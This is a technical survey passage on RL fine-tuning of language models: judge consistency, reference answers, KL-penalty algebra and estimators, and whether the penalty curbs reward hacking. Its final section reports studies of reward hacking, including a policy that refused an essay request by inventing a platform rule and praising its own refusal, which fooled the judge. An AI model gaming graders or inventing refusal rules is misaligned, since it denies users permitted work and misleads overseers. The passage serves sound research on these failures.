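### Preferences that run in a circle

A win-rate reward ranks the policy's answers by how often they beat the frozen model's answers. This works only if the judge's preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A judge may instead prefer C to A, perhaps because it favors accuracy in one comparison and detail in the next. A policy could then beat the frozen model more and more often while losing to its own earlier checkpoints.

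*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, using two measures. The first is the percentage of prompts on which the judge's three verdicts about a trio of models contradict each other. The second uses the judge's probabilities to capture smaller deviations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, A should beat C with probability 0.69. The second measure averages the distance between the observed and predicted probabilities over the three pairs.

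GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, gave contradictory verdicts on 4.0 per cent of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave contradictory verdicts on 21 to 23 per cent of prompts regardless of the gap. These figures include inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues stopped treating near-even verdicts as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to 0.25 and 2.9 per cent, so complete cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare.

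Even so, the choice of opponent changed the rankings. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

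Judging is hard during training because the policy and the reference begin as the same model, so their answers start out similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on two sets of answers, one written by six models of very different ability and the other by a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the second set. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People also changed about a third of their verdicts on complex tasks.

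Inconsistency also varies by judge and by prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 when they judge long answers to questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of trios of summaries formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle.

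Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that low average cycle rates hide problems with particular documents. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent judge, chance explains the result well enough. Eight summaries form 56 trios, so if its 0.8 per cent cycle rate were spread evenly, about 36 per cent of documents would have at least one cycle, and 33 per cent did. Mistral Small's cycles, however, were concentrated, and one document had cycles in 30 per cent of its trios.

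Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament as a remedy. It compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. To save money, they also tried matching each new model only with opponents near its level. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 5 pairings instead of 19, with almost the same accuracy.

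The equivalent in training is to compare the policy's answers with one another, as one version of *RRC* does. Eight answers then require 28 comparisons per prompt instead of 8, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. This also removes the fixed standard, so one answer will rank first even if all eight are bad. Using several different reference models keeps an outside standard and reduces the influence of any one of them.

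Changes to the judge's instructions help less. In Feng and colleagues' tests, asking judges to write their own criteria first reduced contradictions across a set of answers by 11 per cent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that a checklist helped slightly, but that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step raised the number of prompts with contradictory judgements from 68 to 153, out of about 800.

### One unlucky reference answer

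A language model can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next, and a stored reference answer is just one attempt. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that even two identical models will get different results on some prompts by chance.

An unusually good or bad reference answer can distort the rewards for the whole group of answers compared with it. Suppose the frozen model's answers to a prompt usually score 4, and the policy writes four answers that score 2, 3, 5 and 6. Against a typical reference answer, two win and two lose. If the stored answer happens to be a rare 1, all four win and get the same reward under a 0/1 scheme, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A stored answer that scores 7 would make all four lose. If the program reuses the stored answer, it repeats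 the error on every pass through the data.

Using several reference answers fixes this. With nine references that score 4 and one that scores 1, the two weaker answers beat 10 per cent of the references and the two stronger ones beat them all, so the reward again separates the two pairs. If an answer has an even chance of beating a random reference answer, the standard error of its measured win rate falls from 0.5 with one reference to 0.25 with four and 0.16 with ten.

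Using several reference answers per prompt may help little in practice, since luck also averages out over thousands of prompts. This could be why Fu and colleagues found that one reference answer worked about as well as ten. Drawing a new reference answer each time a prompt comes up would also keep a bad one from being reused, as long as every answer in the group is compared with the same reference.

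Corvelo Benz and colleagues reduce the role of luck by having the models draw tokens with the same random numbers. On tests with checkable answers, this reached the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples, and they expect it to work best for similar models, such as fine-tuned versions of one original. In pairwise comparisons, however, sharing random numbers can change the win rates and even the ranking of three or more models, however many samples one collects. For example, two identical models that share random numbers write the same text and always tie, whereas with separate random numbers each wins about half of the contests that don't end in a tie.

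Sampling from both models with the same random numbers works better for a final evaluation than for a reward. GRPO needs varied answers to each prompt, so each answer would need its own matching reference answer, and the rewards within a group would no longer be comparable.

More samples from the same frozen model can't remove its consistent flaws. If the model gives the wrong date in nine answers out of ten, a set of ten references will mostly repeat the error. The same applies to padding or an odd format. References from other models help only with flaws those models don't share. A human-written reference avoids the frozen model's habits, but it is also only one sample and may get facts wrong or leave them out, so checking against documents is still useful.

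## The KL penalty step by step

A KL penalty needs only the probabilities that the frozen model assigns to the policy's text, not a judge or a reference answer. Because its formula is simple, we can calculate what a perfectly trained policy would do and which of the frozen model's behaviors it would keep.

### The objective and its per-token form

For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

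Both averages, written E, are over the answers y that the policy writes. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. An answer that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes 0.69 nats, and one that is half as probable contributes −0.69. A single answer can therefore have a negative value, but the average over all answers is never negative.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

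log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t | y_<t)/π_ref(y_t | y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. In Lambert's short implementation, the policy writes an answer, both models process the finished text once, and the program subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token in the answer from the policy's. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference model. The differences are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers this answer's reward by 0.11. Small differences add up in long answers. A difference of 0.01 nats on each of 1,000 tokens comes to 10 nats.

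### What a perfectly trained policy would do

The best possible policy follows from a few lines of algebra.

1. Write the reward as r(y) = β·log(exp(r(y)/β)) and move it inside the logarithm. The objective becomes J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y)/(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].
2. The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), gives a distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
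3. In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues that it helps to think of training with a KL penalty as matching this target distribution, as well as maximizing reward minus a penalty.

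Suppose a prompt has three answers. The reference model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.90 and the correct answers B and C with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.5, we multiply the probabilities of the correct answers by e², or 7.39, which gives 0.90, 0.665 and 0.074 for A, B and C. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.639, gives the middle row for a trained policy in this table.

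| | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy is still wrong more than half the time. Its objective is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.25. Staying at the reference model would score 0.10, and always answering correctly would score 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15.

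### What carries over from the reference model

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference model. In the table, B is nine times as probable as C in every row. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not make a rare answer more probable relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

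The optimal policy therefore keeps the frozen model's relative probabilities among answers that earn the same reward. If 90 per cent of the frozen model's answers at a given reward level contain the same factual error, 90 per cent of the optimal policy's answers at that level will too. A 0/1 win-rate reward produces many ties, because every answer that beats the reference earns exactly 1.

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the policy's probability for that answer stays at zero, however high the reward. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice a high enough reward can still make an unlikely answer more likely. But the policy has to write an answer before the reward can reinforce it, and it may never write one that is extremely improbable under the reference model.

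When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as win rates do, the penalty also prevents training from changing the odds between two answers by more than a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05, so the limit hardly restrains training when β is small.

The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* loosens the limit further. It divides the reward differences by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty. In a group of eight answers with four wins, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the reward counts double, which has the same effect as halving β. With seven wins and one loss, the reward counts three times. The penalty therefore gets weaker relative to the reward as the policy gets close to winning every time. Once every answer in a group wins, the reward differences are zero and only the penalty is left. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025),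 a report on a later open-weight model from the same company, subtracts the group average without dividing, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward stays fixed at β.

The formula also implies that only a strong KL penalty would keep a win-rate reward from saturating and leave many losses to learn from. If half of the frozen model's own answers to a prompt would win, the optimal policy wins 88 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, 99.3 per cent at β = 0.2 and over 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1.

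### The KL price of a behaviour

Any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as being correct or containing a table, has a price in KL. The cheapest way to make it more common is to scale up all the answers that have it by one factor and scale down all the others by another. Dymetman works out the cost for answers that pass a checker, and the same formula holds for any such property. If its share of answers is a under the reference model and μ under the policy, the cost is at least

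μ·log(μ/a) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − a))

For a behaviour that becomes certain, this reduces to −log a.

| Share under the reference model | Share under the policy | Minimum KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Every answer | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 2 | Every answer | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 |

The KL penalty depends on how rarely the frozen model produced a behaviour, not on how much the behaviour matters. Opening every answer with a harmless phrase that the frozen model used once in 1,000 answers adds 6.9 nats of KL. If the frozen model answers a medical question correctly half the time, training the policy to always answer it wrongly adds only 0.69 nats.

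Rare behaviours can also become much more common with almost no penalty, as long as they stay fairly rare. In the bottom row of the table, a behaviour becomes a hundred times as frequent, but the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats because it averages over all answers and most of them hardly change. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0036. If the behaviour gets a reward of 1 and other answers get 0, the average reward rises by 0.0099, which is more than the penalty.

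The behaviour would become more common than 1 in 100. The optimal policy would show it in 69 per cent of its answers at β = 0.1, but in only 1.5 per cent at β = 0.2. Doubling β can therefore stop a rare trick from taking over, but a developer who doesn't know how rare the trick was can't tell in advance whether a given β is large enough.

Dymetman also complains that the value of β is a poor guide to the result. Reaching a success rate of 90 per cent requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference model already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it needs no training. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate, estimating the reference model's rate from a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two.

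The same problem arises within a single run, because prompts differ in difficulty. With β at 0.23, the optimal policy raises a 10 per cent success rate to 90 per cent, a 1 per cent rate to only 45 per cent, and a 50 per cent rate to almost 99 per cent. A fixed β therefore limits the policy most on the hardest prompts.

### Three ways to estimate the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Programs estimate it from the answers the policy actually writes, usually with one of three formulas:

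- **K1:** log(π/π_ref)
- **K2:** ½·[log(π/π_ref)]²
- **K3:** π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.144. K1 gives 0.693 for one token and −0.405 for the other, which average 0.144. K3 gives 0.193 and 0.095, which also average 0.144 but vary much less from token to token. K2 averages 0.161, which is slightly too high.

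Training needs the penalty's gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, and an estimate of the penalty can have the right average but the wrong gradient. K3, which GRPO uses, looks like the best choice only if the gradient is ignored. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found incorrect gradients in widely used open-source training code and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

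The mistake depends on where the program puts the estimate. PPO subtracts it from the reward as a plain number, so answers with a high estimate get a lower reward and become less probable. GRPO adds it to the loss, which the program differentiates in order to lower it. Changing the weights affects the KL divergence by changing both the ratio π/π_ref for each answer and which answers the policy produces. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the ratio.

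The table shows how strongly each version pushes on an answer that is ten times as probable as under the reference model, and on one that is a tenth as probable. A positive number lowers the answer's probability and a negative number raises it. The last column gives the results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four of these versions.

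| Version | Ten times as probable | A tenth as probable | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.30 | −2.30 | Correct | Stable |
| K2 in the loss | 2.30 | −2.30 | Correct | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | 0.90 | −9.00 | That of the reversed KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 1.40 | 6.70 | Wrong | Partial or full collapse |

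Using K1 as a loss term pushes down the probability of every sampled answer equally hard, regardless of the probability the reference model gives it. Since probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average and leave only noise, so this version doesn't penalize drift from the reference model at any value of β.

Using K3 in the reward is harmful. An answer that has become rarer than it was under the reference model should get a bonus, but K3 is never negative, so it penalizes the answer and makes it rarer still. This feedback probably explains the collapses, which Shah and colleagues attribute more generally to this version's large bias and variance.

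*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two correct versions, K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss, give the same gradient provided the answers come from the current policy. K2 is the only one of the three whose average differs from the true KL divergence, but it is also the only one that gives the correct gradient when put directly into the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a compromise in the training library verl, which reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient.

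### What K3 in the loss really penalises

K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, limits new behaviour only weakly but very strongly resists the loss of old behaviour. Its push on an answer that has become more probable never exceeds 1, even when the answer is a thousand times as probable as before and the correct push would be 6.9. For an answer that has become a hundredth as probable, the push is −99 instead of the correct −4.6.

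Tang and Munos show that, on average, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models swapped. When the penalty applies to whole answers, the optimum is then

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y))

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, correct answers get a total probability of 0.59, compared with 0.45 under the standard penalty. At β = 0.1 the order is reversed, with 0.91 against 0.9996. So the same β can allow more change or less, depending on the version. Answers with equal rewards keep their 9 to 1 ratio in both.

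In practice, programs apply the penalty one token at a time, which causes a further error. An early token can lead the answer into a passage to which the reference model assigns very low probability, but a loss computed separately for each token doesn't penalize the early token for that later passage. Tang and Munos correct this by penalizing each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens.

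The practical effect of these errors is less clear. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and using K3 in the loss gave about as much reward for a given KL divergence as using the correct version. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by lowering the KL divergence between them. That model improved steadily with the correct version but only a little with K3.

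Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary reinforcement learning. With β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward rather than K3 in the loss gave Qwen2.5-7B relative gains of 6 per cent on mathematics tests and 19 per cent on university-level science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. The penalty was 50 times as strong as in Tang and Munos's experiment, which may be why its exact form mattered more. Another difference is that Tang and Munos measured reward during training, while Shah and colleagues tested the finished models.

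Another error arises when a program updates the policy several times on one batch, because the answers come from the old policy, π_old, and no longer represent what the current policy would write. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by multiplying K3 by π/π_old before differentiating. This factor reweights the old samples and also lets the gradient capture how the policy's choice of tokens changes, which makes the average gradient for each token correct. According to the paper, uncorrected K3 gave huge weights to tokens that had become much less probable under the policy than under the reference model, and the resulting noise built up and lowered the quality of the answers.

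*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a method with a corrected objective scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME mathematics problems. The method also limits the weights on old samples and updates the reference model during training, so the gain can't be credited to the corrected penalty alone.

### Why diversity falls despite the penalty

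Holding the policy close to the frozen model does not always keep its answers varied, though developers often hope it will. A common test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. After reinforcement learning, a model often does better with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts have become too similar. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports falling pass@k and lost skills in models trained with the standard KL penalty and in those trained without one.

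GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the objective itself. An answer's probability relative to another grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.01, earning 0.1 more multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000, and at β = 0.001 practically only the top answer is left. Where rewards are equal, the policy keeps whatever imbalance the frozen model had. A perfect training algorithm would produce the same result, because this policy maximizes the objective.

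*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, for any fixed KL penalty, a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next best makes the optimal policy use the best one almost exclusively. If the frozen model uses two strategies equally often, a reward difference of 4.6 times β is enough for the optimal policy to use the better one 99 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, that difference is only 0.46.

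When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that uses every correct answer, so the reward gives no reason to stay varied. Dymetman shows that even a very small penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in the same proportions. In the three-answer example, the limit is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C.

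The optimum therefore can't lower pass@k on a prompt the model trains on, because the chance of success on each attempt only rises. When trained models still have lower pass@k than the starting model, the cause must be something else, such as side effects on other prompts or a policy that never reaches the optimum.

Dymetman argues that real policies miss the optimum because it is hard for them to represent. A language model can easily write one memorised answer, but removing every wrong answer while keeping all the correct ones in proportion requires coordinated changes at every token. When β is small, the objective weights correctness far more heavily than staying close to the reference model, so a narrow policy that is nearly always correct scores higher than a varied one that makes a few more mistakes.

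For example, in a toy experiment, a policy had to write three digits from 0 to 2 so that the last matched the first, which allows nine correct sequences. Each digit could depend only on the one before it, so the policy had no access to the first digit when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous digit. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. Other policies of the same type were much closer to the ideal distribution, but the objective never selected them.

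A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a prediction rather than a proof. But a policy that could see all the earlier digits, and so could represent the ideal distribution, also collapsed when β was small. This suggests that the path training takes can cause a collapse even when the model is flexible enough to avoid it.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the frozen model rarely gives. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 × log 9, or 1.10, for C would make it as probable as B, at 0.30 each. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, such bonuses made outputs more diverse without lowering quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which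 a KL penalty can counteract only if developers tune it carefully. Its method divides each reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes no longer get extra reinforcement just for being common.

*The Choice of Divergence* recommends other penalties, such as the reversed KL, which penalises the policy for abandoning answers that the frozen model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't reliably keep answers varied. The formula of Tang and Munos partly supports both sides. At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty protects old behaviour by keeping the zero-reward answer A at 9 per cent, whereas the standard penalty nearly eliminates it. But the reversed penalty leaves the ratio of B to C at 9 to 1, so it doesn't help rare answers that are just as good as common ones.

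### The same tether inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, has no separate KL penalty, but it starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the β·log Z terms cancel. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the better answer y_w beats the worse answer y_l, written entirely in terms of the policy and the frozen model:

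P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Training raises this probability for the stored pairs, so DPO needs neither a reward model nor new answers from the policy. The weight β works as before. For the formula to give 90 per cent, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

The DPO formula depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both answers can become less probable as long as the worse one falls further. Lambert describes a common addition to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the better answer. DPO also compares the two models only on stored text, whereas the penalty in PPO or GRPO measures the distance between them on text the policy currently generates.

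### Who still uses the penalty

Whether published recipes keep the KL penalty depends mainly on the type of reward. Recipes that train on human feedback usually keep it, while some recipes for tasks with checkable answers keep it and others drop it.

| Recipe | Form of the penalty |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | K1 in the reward |
| DeepSeekMath | K3 in the loss |
| DAPO | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Corrected K3 in the loss, with a strength that depends on the domain |

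As Dymetman summarises it, the argument for dropping the penalty is that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model that learns to reason at length has to write text that the frozen model would rarely write, and the penalty lowers its reward for every step of that change. A program that checks the final answer is also harder to fool than a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. Dropping it also saves computation, because training no longer requires running the frozen model on every answer.

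Some results support this. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, lower values of β gave higher accuracy on mathematics problems for both stable versions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

The main argument for keeping a penalty on checkable tasks is that it stabilizes training. To save time, large runs often train the policy on answers written by copies of it that are several updates old. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game, using copies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a small one (β = 0.005) stabilized it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a recipe for long runs that uses K2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference model, as evidence that the penalty prevents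 overfitting in such runs.

A developer who keeps the penalty should check which version the training library applies. The evidence best supports putting K1 in the reward, because its gradient is correct for answers sampled from the current policy and it did better than K3 in the loss in every comparison by Shah and colleagues. A β taken from a recipe that uses another version, or that divides rewards by their standard deviation, may let the model move much more or much less from the reference.

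## Whether the KL penalty stops reward hacking

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, which often came from the reference model. The reward model's scores should be reliable for such answers, so a policy that stays close to the reference model should raise its reward mainly by writing better answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the damage from reward model errors as the penalty's main purpose.

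A standard inequality makes this precise. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to h(y), the size of the reward model's error on an answer y. For any λ above zero:

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ·h(y))]]

The second term depends only on the reward model's errors on the reference model's answers, but the exponential gives rare, large errors a lot of weight, so the penalty limits the average error only loosely. Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99.9 per cent of the reference model's answers and scores the rest 10 points too high. The average error starts at 0.01, but a policy can raise it to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and to 2.2 at 1 nat.

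The argument that the KL penalty stops reward hacking therefore depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the scores are accurate even on answers the reference model rarely gives, a small KL divergence keeps rare bad answers rare, and the reference model is safe to stay close to.

### The penalty as an early stop

Measuring reward hacking requires a measure of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

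The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were:

- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d·(a − b·log d)
- **Best-of-n** (sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest): gold score = d·(a − b·d)

For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while the coefficient b was smaller for larger proxies, so quality peaked at a higher KL divergence. According to the formula, the whole gain is lost once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

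Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle sooner on the same curve, much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between measured and true quality. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

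An early stop can still be valuable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. Without a penalty, the policy ended with a true reward of 9.16, far below the starting model's 16.37. With the best KL weight they tried, it reached 16.81. This is consistent with the earlier result if the unpenalised run went far past its peak. But finding the best weight requires a measure of true quality, and a developer who has one could also use it to pick the best checkpoint.

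*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It measured quality using GPT-4's judgments. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

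### Varying the penalty with judges and loopholes

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained a smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, on the gold judge's labels and used it to score answers from 0 to 9 while training Llama-3.1-8B. Reward hacking was similar at every KL weight they tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). In runs without a penalty, larger judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

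Two details of the experiment weaken it as a test of the penalty. The smaller judge was trained on answers from a pool of other models, so staying near the original Llama model didn't keep the policy close to the judge's training data. The penalty was also part of GRPO's loss, where the common K3 version penalizes new behaviour only weakly, and a penalty in the reward might have been more effective.

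The same study shows that a policy can also exploit a gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained policies, without a KL penalty, against judges that reason before scoring. One policy learned to refuse a request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. The gold judge gave such answers high scores. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. In an experiment that relies on a gold model, this kind of hacking appears as an improvement.

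The KL penalty also changed the results only marginally in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which trained models under systems of rules that contained loopholes. A bonus for varied output and periodic resets of the trained adapter each had a similarly marginal effect. The paper reports a similar pattern when the points deducted for bad outcomes were changed, to as much as 20 times the original. As long as some loophole still increased the reward, the model kept adapting towards it during training.

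### When the penalty preserves a hack

A program that checks answers may accept some wrong ones. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, define the hack fraction as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the frozen model, so the hack fraction for each prompt is the same at every β.

Hacks can still become more common even if their share of passing answers stays the same. Suppose half of the frozen model's answers pass the check, and one in eight of those is a hack. Hacks then make up about 6 per cent of all its answers. If training makes every answer pass and one in eight is still a hack, they make up 12.5 per cent.

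Actual training can change the hack fraction, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen studied this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, where they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer.

When the checker accepted a particular wrong answer on only one problem, training without a KL penalty cut the hack fraction from about 13 to 2.5 per cent. The checker rejected that answer on the other 63 problems, so training on them made it less probable on every problem. A KL penalty would work against this reduction, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the frozen model's higher hack fraction.

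When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the hack fraction depended on the learning rate, and at one setting it rose by 60 percentage points. A KL penalty should help in that case, because it pulls the fraction back towards the frozen model's lower level. The penalty should therefore reduce hacking only if training without it would raise the hack fraction above the frozen model's.

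Evidence on code is less direct. Li, Pandey and Chen cite a preregistered comparison of leaky and stricter test suites, which suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones its base model already wrote. If so, an ideal KL penalty would not change the share of passing programs that are wrong. But they also cite work in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking that began with a small amount of contaminated data. Neither result shows how changing β affects hacking in code.

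### Rare answers with enormous scores

The inequality at the start of this section gives no useful bound if the average of exp(λ·h) is infinite for every λ. This happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than that model.

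Such a policy writes answers with extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose a fraction 10/t of its answers have scoring errors above t, which raises its average score by roughly 10 or more. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's answers have such errors with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t).

| Error size t | Share under the policy | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
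|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

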